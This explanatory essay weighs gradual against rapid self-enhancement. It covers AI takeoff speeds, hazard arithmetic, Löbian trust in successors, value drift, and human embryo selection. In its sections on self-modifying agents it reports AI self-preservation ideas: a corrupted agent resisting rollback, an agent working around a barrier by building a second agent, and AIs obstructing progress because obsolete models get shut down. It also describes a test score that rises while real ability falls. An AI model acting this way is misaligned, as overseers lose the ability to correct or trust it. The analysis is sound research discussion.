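# Is Gradual Self-Enhancement Safer Than Rapid Capability Jumps?

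## What is being compared: pace, step size and safety

An agent self-enhances when it deliberately increases its own abilities, either by changing itself or by building a successor meant to carry on its aims. The agent may be a person, a piece of software, or a society that builds ever more capable machines. Each has to decide how fast to go, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether slow growth is safer.

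An emulated mind is a human brain scanned in enough detail to run as software. Nobody has made one, but such a mind could double its working memory, live with the change for a month, and then decide about the next upgrade, or it could install a hundred upgrades at once. One danger is value drift, an unintended change in what the agent wants. The cautious route lets the emulation compare itself with a saved copy and go back. An emulation that runs a hundred times faster than a human brain would live through ten years of experience in about five weeks, so its values could change a lot in that time. In the discussion under *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant expected a faster copy to diverge quickly, because their own values had changed over ten ordinary years. Another replied that people usually endorse the way their values change.

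The second case is a society that lets AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. It can't return to a saved copy of itself, and its many developers want different things, but it does have some controls. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists several possible restrictions, including a monthly limit on capability gains and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. A monthly limit restricts pace, the capability gained per unit of calendar time, while a pause for testing restricts step size, the capability gained between one test and the next.

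Pace and step size are easy to confuse because step size depends on pace. If capability doubles every four months, an inspector who tests once a year sees a system eight times as capable as the last one, while an inspector who tests every month sees one about 19 percent more capable. A society can therefore shrink its steps by testing more often, without slowing down. The extra tests help only if somebody can understand the results and act on them before the next system is ready, and a faster pace leaves less time to do so.

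### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-enhancement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

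Later writers have mostly cited the passage as a warning, but the argument for speed also goes back to Good. He wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

Good's argument does not specify how long each machine needs to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this interval the generation time and pictures growth as a staircase, in which the rise of each stair is the gain in capability per generation and the run is the generation time. Growth can approach a vertical line only if the run shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes, say, six months, growth may still be extremely fast, but no increase in the gain per generation can make it approach a vertical line.

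Researchers call self-enhancement recursive self-improvement when each gain in ability makes the next gain easier or faster, but they define the term more or less broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and even cases where the gains soon taper off. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic reports that AI already speeds up its research, so the process has begun by the broader definition, but the company said in June that "We are not there yet" by the narrower one.

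A month earlier, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published its own concerns in December 2025. Anthropic's June essay also asked for the option to slow or pause frontier development, which is a form of pacing. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites critics who doubted both the request's sincerity and its feasibility.

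### When it starts, how long it lasts, how large the jumps are

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People who argue about a "fast" or "slow" takeoff may mean any of three things.

AI researchers call estimates of the starting date "timelines". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show how widely these estimates differ for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. The median estimate in a 2023 expert survey is 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, while some heads of leading AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma, Bhatt and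 colleagues rightly treat the speed of takeoff as a separate dispute, because two people can agree on 2030 as the start and disagree about whether the rest takes days or decades.

The second dimension is how long a takeoff lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

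Takeoffs also differ in continuity, or how large the jumps in capability are along the way. A five-year takeoff might still include one afternoon when a new training method takes a system beyond what its developers know how to test. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy, gives a reason continuity matters apart from the takeoff's length. Developers may need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that works better when the two are close in ability.

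Someone can want AI to arrive early and still want it to advance slowly. The essay quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Part of his reasoning concerns overhang, the unused resources, such as chips, that pile up during a delay and allow a sudden jump when it ends. If AI arrives early, before much hardware has piled up, it may advance more smoothly. The essay concedes that a late start with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, if anyone could arrange it. One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed. A reply granted that companies probably have more direct control over the start date than over takeoff speed.

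### Why a "slow" takeoff can be fast

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that doesn't require measuring machine intelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, his definition counts takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles within any single year.

Even Christiano's "slow" world grows quickly by ordinary standards. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly normal for the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano calls a world "slow" if it goes through the 19 percent stage before the 100 percent stage, and "fast" if it reaches the 100 percent stage without doing so.

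There are few historical cases of the second kind. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, for which estimates of output are rough at best.

Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that a slow takeoff in his sense may even reach very powerful AI sooner. In a gradual world, mediocre systems spend years earning money and assisting researchers, and both help build better systems. In an abrupt world, AI contributes little until the end, so human researchers do most of the work at human speed. This was the first point Christiano discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, when Yudkowsky replied to him. It also led the forum writer Raemon to complain, in *“Slow” takeoff is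 a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had more time. Raemon proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI takeoff to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

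World output is also a questionable measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up only a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. That takeoff would look slow to engineers but fast to economists. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues against using output growth to measure takeoff speed. The engineers' view matters more for safety because a dangerous system can exist before it shows up in national accounts.

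### State risk, step risk and hazard

Whether danger grows with time depends on the kind of risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in an online reference work on existential risk, credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk accrues with time spent in a given condition. For example, each night in a house with faulty wiring adds some chance of fire, so moving out sooner is safer. A step risk comes from the move to a new condition. Surgery under general anaesthetic is an example, and operating twice as fast does not halve the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that some writers follow the philosopher Toby Ord in calling this a transition risk.

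Many choices involve both a risk that accumulates over time and a risk taken all at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small chance of death each day. The operation is much more dangerous than any single day of waiting, but it may give the patient many healthy years. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way.

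*State vs. step risk* suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest case of step risk. That fits a takeoff that lasts hours. A takeoff that lasts years looks more like a state risk, such as living with faulty wiring, because people spend those years alongside powerful systems that they only partly understand. The disagreement about speed is partly about which of these pictures is right.

Hazard puts state risk into numbers. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard summed over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year:

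H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−0.12) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent

The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for April's hazard to act on.

The same calculation shows that going slower makes the passage safer only if the monthly hazard falls by a larger factor than the time increases. If a society takes two years instead of one, and the extra care halves the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent, H is still 0.12 and the passage is no safer. Safety knowledge, the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI systems, might reduce the hazard enough.

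### What "safer" can mean

"Safer" means different things depending on whose safety is being considered. For an emulated mind, it may mean keeping its own values after an upgrade. For a society, it usually means avoiding disasters such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. For a person with a terminal illness, it may mean living long enough for AI to find a cure.

One of these can be achieved without the others. If an emulation of a cruel person keeps its values through every upgrade, it succeeds by its own standard but becomes more dangerous to everyone else. A society that postpones advanced AI for a century might avoid catastrophe, but nearly everyone now alive would die in the meantime.

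*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so a year's delay spans some 62 million deaths, many from diseases that a successful superintelligence might cure. Bostrom concludes that, on this view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that, on that view, very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. When he posted the 2026 paper online, he emphasised that it leaves out factors needed to pick the best timeline overall.

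### The main reasons on each side

For slow growth in small steps:

- People can find the faults of moderately powerful systems before anyone builds very powerful ones.
- AI-driven research could speed up the growth of capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond.
- A single misaligned AI that helps to build its successors could corrupt all of them, and a slower process leaves more time to catch it.
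- Under steady progress a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, whereas a sharp upward bend could put the leader many effective years ahead, as Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

For speed:

- A shorter passage means less time exposed to whatever state risks come with it.
- Every year of delay costs lives that advanced AI might have saved, and prolongs exposure to other threats that it might have countered, such as war and new bioweapons.
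- A slowdown can build up an overhang and end in a larger jump than the one it prevented.
- Safety researchers may learn most from powerful systems, so time spent waiting for those systems may be worth less than time spent working with them.
- A careful developer that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one.

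## Reasoning about an agent that changes itself in steps

Take a single agent that has no rivals and no deadline. It can rewrite itself, and it can make the same total gain in one jump or in many small steps. The argument for small steps has four premises:

1. The agent wants to keep its aims.
2. It can't fully predict what a smarter version of itself will do.
3. It can check and undo a small change more reliably than a large one.
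4. Each safe gain makes it better at checking the next change.

"Wants" is shorthand. It means that the agent picks actions that further its aims, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it.

### Why an agent would protect its aims

The standard argument that agents will protect their goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a better algorithm brings lasting benefits and even a subtle change of goals does lasting damage, at least by the agent's original standards. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Before the change, the agent would consider that future a disaster. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely and deliberate before each change.

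Omohundro listed three exceptions. An agent's aims might refer to the stored record of those aims, so that editing the record satisfies them. The record might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, because a visible one deters attackers. The last is the most realistic, since it gives an agent among rivals a reason to change its aims on purpose.

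An agent can also protect only the aims it can identify. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. Omohundro's argument does not cover the safeguards that people put around an agent's aims, either. One proposed safeguard, quantilization, has an agent choose at random among, say, the top 1 percent of a trusted set of actions, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A quantilizing agent has no special reason to pass this restraint on to its successor.

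### Trusting a smarter reasoner

If an agent could predict every move of its smarter successor, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises. Since the agent can't foresee its successor's actions, it has to trust the successor on general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Similarly, a driver visiting a new city chooses the route in advance and leaves the details to their later self.

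Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in formal logic in 2013. They asked which agents would approve of building another agent of the same design. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor. In their set-up, an agent acts only after it has proved that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

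A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 stands in the way. Suppose the agent accepts the principle "if I can prove that an action is safe, then it is safe". Pick any action, however dangerous, and call the following sentence L: "If L has a proof, then this action is safe." Formal logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the agent can prove L, and it can also prove that L has a proof.
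2. From those two results, it can prove that the action is safe.
3. By the principle, the action is safe.
4. So if L has a proof, the action is safe. That is L itself, and the agent has just proved it.
5. L therefore has a proof, so the action is safe.

The agent never looked at the action, so it would approve any action. To stay consistent, it must give up the principle, and then it can't vouch for a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

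Smaller steps don't avoid the obstacle, because it arises even when the successor is an exact copy. One workaround is for the agent to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, since a formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But this favours large steps, because an agent that starts with a hundred levels of strength can make only a hundred changes, whatever their size. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the decline, though with odd side effects. In one of them, each agent ends up believing that standard set theory contradicts itself.

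An agent that trusts its later selves without any reason also goes wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes a procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts a later self to do it.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Nik Weaver, explains that delegating is harder than acting because an agent has to approve in advance every judgement the other agent might make, rather than just one of its own. Weaver suggests that the first agent could let the second prove theorems but not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, and proposes two replacements.

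Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for such agents. In the paper, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it has no later self to trust.

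For a more realistic agent, which decides what to do as each situation arises, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that the agent never works against itself. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". "Self-modification" in these theorems also means fixing in advance what the agent will do in some situation, not becoming smarter. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, a follow-up paper treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to the risk of a real upgrade. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that tiling results are still far from offering concrete advice.

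In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) thinks that MIRI's researchers gave the Löbian obstacle too much attention, since proofs are never completely reliable in practice. The formal description may omit something important, the proof-checking software may have a bug, and the people who run it make mistakes. That seems right for the question of step size, because an agent that can't prove its successor safe has to rely on imperfect checks, and the case for small steps depends on how well those checks work.

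### Imperfect checks

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every possible update that improves an agent and reject every one that doesn't. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on its own code and uses the result to decide how to behave. If the check accepts the update, it performs badly, and if the check rejects it, it would have performed well. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help. Keeping the check secret makes such an update harder to construct, but the update still exists.

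Either demand is easy to meet alone. For example, a check that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A more useful check accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a "Gödel machine". But such a check misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the update, and it doesn't cover checks that consult a human.

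The advantage of small changes is practical. Bukatin suggests running a new component slowly at first and speeding it up as confidence grows, or installing it in only a few copies of the system. Some copies from older generations could keep running unchanged. A slightly improved version has no overwhelming advantage over these older copies, so they have a chance to contain it if something is wrong. Small changes also make it easier to work out how a system differs from its predecessor.

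The premise that each gain improves the next check is less secure. A slightly smarter agent may be able to verify changes it couldn't verify before, but its successor will also be more complicated. Small steps get safer as the agent improves only if its skill at checking grows faster than the difficulty of checking its successors.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent wants to make a total gain of 1, in n equal steps. A step of size d corrupts its aims with probability 0.2 × dᵏ, where k sets how quickly the risk grows with the size of the step. Each of the n steps has size 1/n, so the probability that at least one of them corrupts the agent is

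P = 1 − (1 − 0.2/nᵏ)ⁿ

| Number of steps | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 87% |

With k = 2, halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, so the total risk falls even though there are twice as many steps. With k = 1, the number of steps hardly matters. With k = 0.5, a single jump is safest. The cumulative hazard H over n steps is roughly 0.2 × n¹⁻ᵏ, which shrinks as n grows only if k is greater than 1.

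Nobody knows the value of k for a real agent, but it depends on where the faults come from. If they come from pairs of changes that clash, k is near 2, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. Ten changes made at once, for example, contain 45 pairs. If most of the danger comes from modifying the system at all, small changes are nearly as risky as large ones and k is close to 0.

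*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) assumes something like k = 1. In its model, a system's alignment with its true objective declines in proportion to how much its parameters change. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured result. If it holds, the total loss depends on how much the parameters change along the way, not how fast, so a system that takes an indirect path loses more than one that reaches the same point directly. The model's remedy is to refresh the system's standard of success from outside, for instance with new human data.

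A real agent might face both kinds of risk. Suppose each change carries a fixed 0.2 percent chance of an error during installation, on top of the k = 2 risk. The total risk is then about 20 percent for one jump, 4 percent for ten steps, and 18 percent for a hundred steps. There is a best step size, and much smaller steps lose most of the benefit.

The agent may also check itself after every step and undo any corruption it finds. With k = 1, and ignoring the risk of retrying a step, a check that catches nine in ten corruptions regardless of step size leaves a risk of about 2 percent, whether the agent takes ten steps or one jump. Small steps are safer if the check works less well after a big change. If it catches only half of the corruptions after a full jump, the jump leaves a risk of 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent for the ten steps. So small steps help if risk grows faster than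 step size, or if the agent catches errors between small steps that it would miss after a large one.

### When every version approves the next

The example treats corruption as a single event that a check either catches or misses. Values may instead drift by amounts too small for anyone to object to. If each version keeps 99 percent of its predecessor's priorities, the hundredth successor keeps about 37 percent of the original's. The original might have fought to prevent that last version, even though every version approved the next. This is the most serious objection to small steps, because their size makes each change look acceptable.

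Moser and colleagues construct a case in which this happens without cheating or any change in the test. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another, so the score rises to 1 while the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed falls to 9. After five such updates, the agent has its best score yet, 5, but can solve only 5 tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

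*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when an agent revises its improvement process, the new process may relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so a guarantee for one version doesn't carry over to the next. Researchers have begun to measure how the aims of systems built on language models drift over short sequences of updates, but whether those aims survive long sequences is an open question.

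Some drift is growth, and few people of forty would give their ten-year-old self a veto over their lives. Bukatin argues that the properties worth preserving can't be fixed permanently, because people and AI systems will have to refine them as they learn. But a corrupted version would approve of itself too, so a judge outside the chain of versions has to decide whether a change was growth or corruption.

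A saved copy of the first version could supervise the changes by comparing each later version with the first, so that small departures add up. If it tolerates a total departure of 5 percent and each step adds 1 percent, it refuses the sixth step. But the copy never gets smarter, while the versions it judges do. *Embedded Agency* compares the smarter agent to an adult who tries to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler makes a poor supervisor, and the adult can make it seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

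Another option is to prevent the agent from modifying part of itself. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, one participant proposed leaving the top level of the learning procedure fixed while everything below it improves. Demski replied that a system nobody fully understands might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. Omohundro had the more general doubt that a capable agent treats a barrier as a problem to solve. If it can't edit its own code, it might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation.

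Omohundro's argument also applies to a corrupted agent. It has aims too, so the reasoning that made the original careful gives it a reason to resist rollback. Someone else, such as a human operator or an older copy, must therefore hold the power to restore the original. Small steps help here because the new version is not much more capable than whoever holds the backup. Even then, rollback can't undo what the corrupted version did in the world.

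### An agent that declines to improve itself

An agent that cannot find a reliable check might refuse to go on. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would refuse. On the usual account, a highly capable AI threatens people because its aims may differ from theirs and almost any aim gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. Salib observes that a smarter successor threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons.

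An AI may be unable to copy its goal into a successor, because training may give a system aims that differ from the goal its designers specified. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Salib suggests that an AI rewarded for making paper clips might similarly come to care about bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might care about casting metal instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure.

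Even an exact copy of an AI may be its rival. If the AI cares about the metal that it bends itself, the copy will care about the metal that the copy bends, so the two will compete for metal.

An AI's decision about self-improvement depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own aims. Salib examines the orders in which these abilities could appear.

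| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognising risk, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improving, recognising risk, aligning | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising risk | Improves without pausing | High |
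| Aligning first, the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely, assuming that easier abilities appear before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has aims and that a smarter system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a successor looks harder still, because most ways of building a capable system don't produce an aligned one. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, that would also be good news, because humans would probably solve it soon.

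Salib's barrier would protect humans least from the AIs that find it easiest to improve themselves. An AI with a simple aim, such as making paper clips, may find it easier to verify that a successor shares its aim than an AI that cares about everything people care about, so the barrier would hold it back less. An AI that has learned to align successors with itself is no safer for humans as a result. A careless AI might also recognise the risk and build a successor anyway, as people are doing now.

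An AI could also choose improvements that barely affect its aims, such as faster chips or better tools. Salib grants that faster hardware would be relatively low-risk. But building better chips would probably require large physical projects, which people might notice. A very large increase in speed could also change an agent's priorities even if its code stayed the same. These objections are weaker for improvements such as a better search tool, which need no new factory. Several modest gains of that kind could take an AI well past the predicted plateau.

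An AI that expects its developers to replace it has less to lose from a gamble. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models, and sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress. It could equally be a reason for an AI to build a successor that might share some of its aims before the developers build one that shares none.

The AI may not be the one that decides whether to improve itself. Salib's argument covers only systems that make this choice themselves. It explicitly excludes AI tools that people use to build better AI, as Anthropic's researchers already do. Salib suggests that AIs might resist such a race more easily than humans can, for instance by showing one another their code to prove their intentions. But an AI that follows instructions to help train its successor never has to decide whether the successor is a threat.

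## Evidence from human enhancement

Nobody has made a person vastly more intelligent, so nobody has tested whether large cognitive enhancement is safer when it happens slowly. The evidence is indirect and comes from what biologists know about how the brain evolved, statistical estimates of what genetic selection could achieve, and reasoning about minds that run as software.

### A brain whose parts depend on one another

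In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people can't become much smarter by boosting one part of the brain, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. His main example was Williams syndrome, in which people lack a stretch of chromosome 7. As children they show little fear of strangers, and they often speak early and fluently, but some never learn basic arithmetic.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon traced this pattern to the relative size of brain regions. In people with Williams syndrome, the back of the cortex, which helps process shapes, is smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes are close to normal size. Signals from the frontal lobes, including those that draw attention to people and speech, therefore dominate more often. If he is right, enlarging the frontal lobes of a healthy brain might also have lopsided effects.

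Deacon's explanation is open to dispute. People with the syndrome may talk well because talking is what they can practise, and their speech contains more grammatical errors than a casual listener notices. Missing genes are also a poor model of careful enhancement. But the syndrome shows that one genetic change can alter both a person's abilities and their feelings about other people, so a change meant to raise ability could cause value drift.

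Yudkowsky also worried that later changes may be more likely to break something than earlier ones, because each change takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved. If the danger depends on the total change, small steps don't make the end result safer, though they may reveal a problem while there is still time to stop. One reader replied that the brain can rewire itself, so a person might adapt to a slightly larger frontal cortex over a few years and then be ready for another small increase. In that case, the time between steps would matter as well as their size. The evidence for such rewiring comes largely from people who recover from brain damage, and regaining a lost ability may be easier than exceeding the normal range.

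### Why evolution has not already done it

The 2009 essay builds on an older idea, which Yudkowsky stated in *Algernon's Law* (1996): "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation made people much smarter without serious drawbacks, it would probably have spread already, so an easy and dramatic improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback.

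The discussion under *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* includes a possible example of an enhancement with a delayed harm. Researchers linked a rare mutation to a gain of roughly 25 IQ points, but carriers start to go blind in their twenties. The link to IQ is uncertain because it rests on a single family. If it is real, someone who examined the carriers at fifteen might have seen only the benefit.

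A more careful version of the law comes from Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, who turn it into a question to ask of any proposed enhancement: if it is such a good idea, why haven't people already evolved that way? They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer:

- Conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. A hungrier brain was a liability when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries can easily eat more.
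- People want something that evolution did not favour. Contraception reduces the number of children people have, but many people value the control it gives them.
- Evolution could not get there. Removing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one. Natural selection could not shrink it gradually, whereas a surgeon can take it out in one operation.

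The appendix is a counterexample to the general case for small steps, because every small change to it makes things worse and only the large one helps. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 1996 that a designer could combine several changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, a combination that evolution might need an extremely long time to assemble. But the designer would have to get the whole combination right, because testing the intermediate stages would harm people.

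A good answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question removes one reason to be suspicious of an enhancement, but it doesn't show that the enhancement works, and they still want clinical trials. The answer is unclear for some familiar drugs. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) advises caution because sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

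### How large a step each route takes

The main routes to enhancement differ in how much they change at once, how soon anyone can see the results, and whether the change is reversible.

| Route | Size of one step | When the effects show | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Small | Hours to years | Usually, by stopping |
| Embryo selection | A few IQ points at most | As the child grows up | No |
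| Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory | Potentially very large | As the final child grows up | No |
| Gene editing of embryos | Small for one edit, possibly large for many | As the child grows up | No |
| Brain emulation | Any size | As fast as the emulation runs | Yes, from a saved copy |

Drugs are the easiest of these to test in small steps, but the user has to notice their effects. One person who took the antidepressant Lexapro reported more energy, a better mood, and a tendency to get into pointless arguments. They thought a less introspective person might not have noticed the arguing.

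In embryo selection, a couple has several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory estimates each embryo's traits from its DNA, and the couple implants the one with the best score. In 2014 Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman estimated what this could do for intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

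Expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting one embryo in ten each generation would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. They gave these figures as upper limits because they expected diminishing returns.

Later estimates of the gain from one generation are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, and about 3 with the best genetic predictor then available. Embryos often fail to survive freezing or to implant, so the top-ranked one may never become a child. With these losses included, the estimated gains for two groups of IVF patients were only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

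Two more recent estimates, from opposite sides of the debate, both put the gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, gives this as the most that even an optimal predictor of its kind could achieve. *How to Make Superbabies*, whose author has a gene-editing company, gives the same figure and calculates that a gain of 11.5 points would take 200 embryos. If each generation gained 6 points, five generations would add 30, before any diminishing returns.

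Genetic scores are also less accurate for choosing between embryos than for comparing unrelated adults, according to the economist Patrick Turley in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*. Selection for height is also unreliable, even though height is easier to measure than intelligence. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a test on real families. In five of them, the child predicted to be tallest was shorter than the family average.

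With gains this small, ordinary embryo selection is fairly weak but also fairly safe. The couple chooses among children they might have had anyway, and a gain of a few points is well within the normal differences between siblings.

### Many generations without a test

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful technique, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less, so ten generations could pass in five years. Scientists can't yet do this reliably with human cells.

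Iterated selection produces its whole gain in one untested step, even though each generation is only slightly different from the last. Nobody grows up until the final generation, so nobody can find out whether the intermediate ones would have been healthy or sane. Under natural selection, by contrast, people live with a mutation the whole time it is spreading. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation in which a mutation that raises reproductive success by 10 percent takes about 2,300 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, and one that raises it by 0.1 percent takes about 230,000 years.

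Some enthusiasts expect enormous gains from combining many favourable genetic variants. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* notes that broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. It suggests that a similar change in human intelligence could correspond to an IQ above 1,000, though such a score may not mean anything. Discussing iterated selection, Shulman warned against relying on farm animals as a guide. Breeders increased traits such as milk and meat production at the expense of the animals' ability to survive in the wild. Intelligence was useful in the wild, so evolution has probably already made more of the easy improvements to it.

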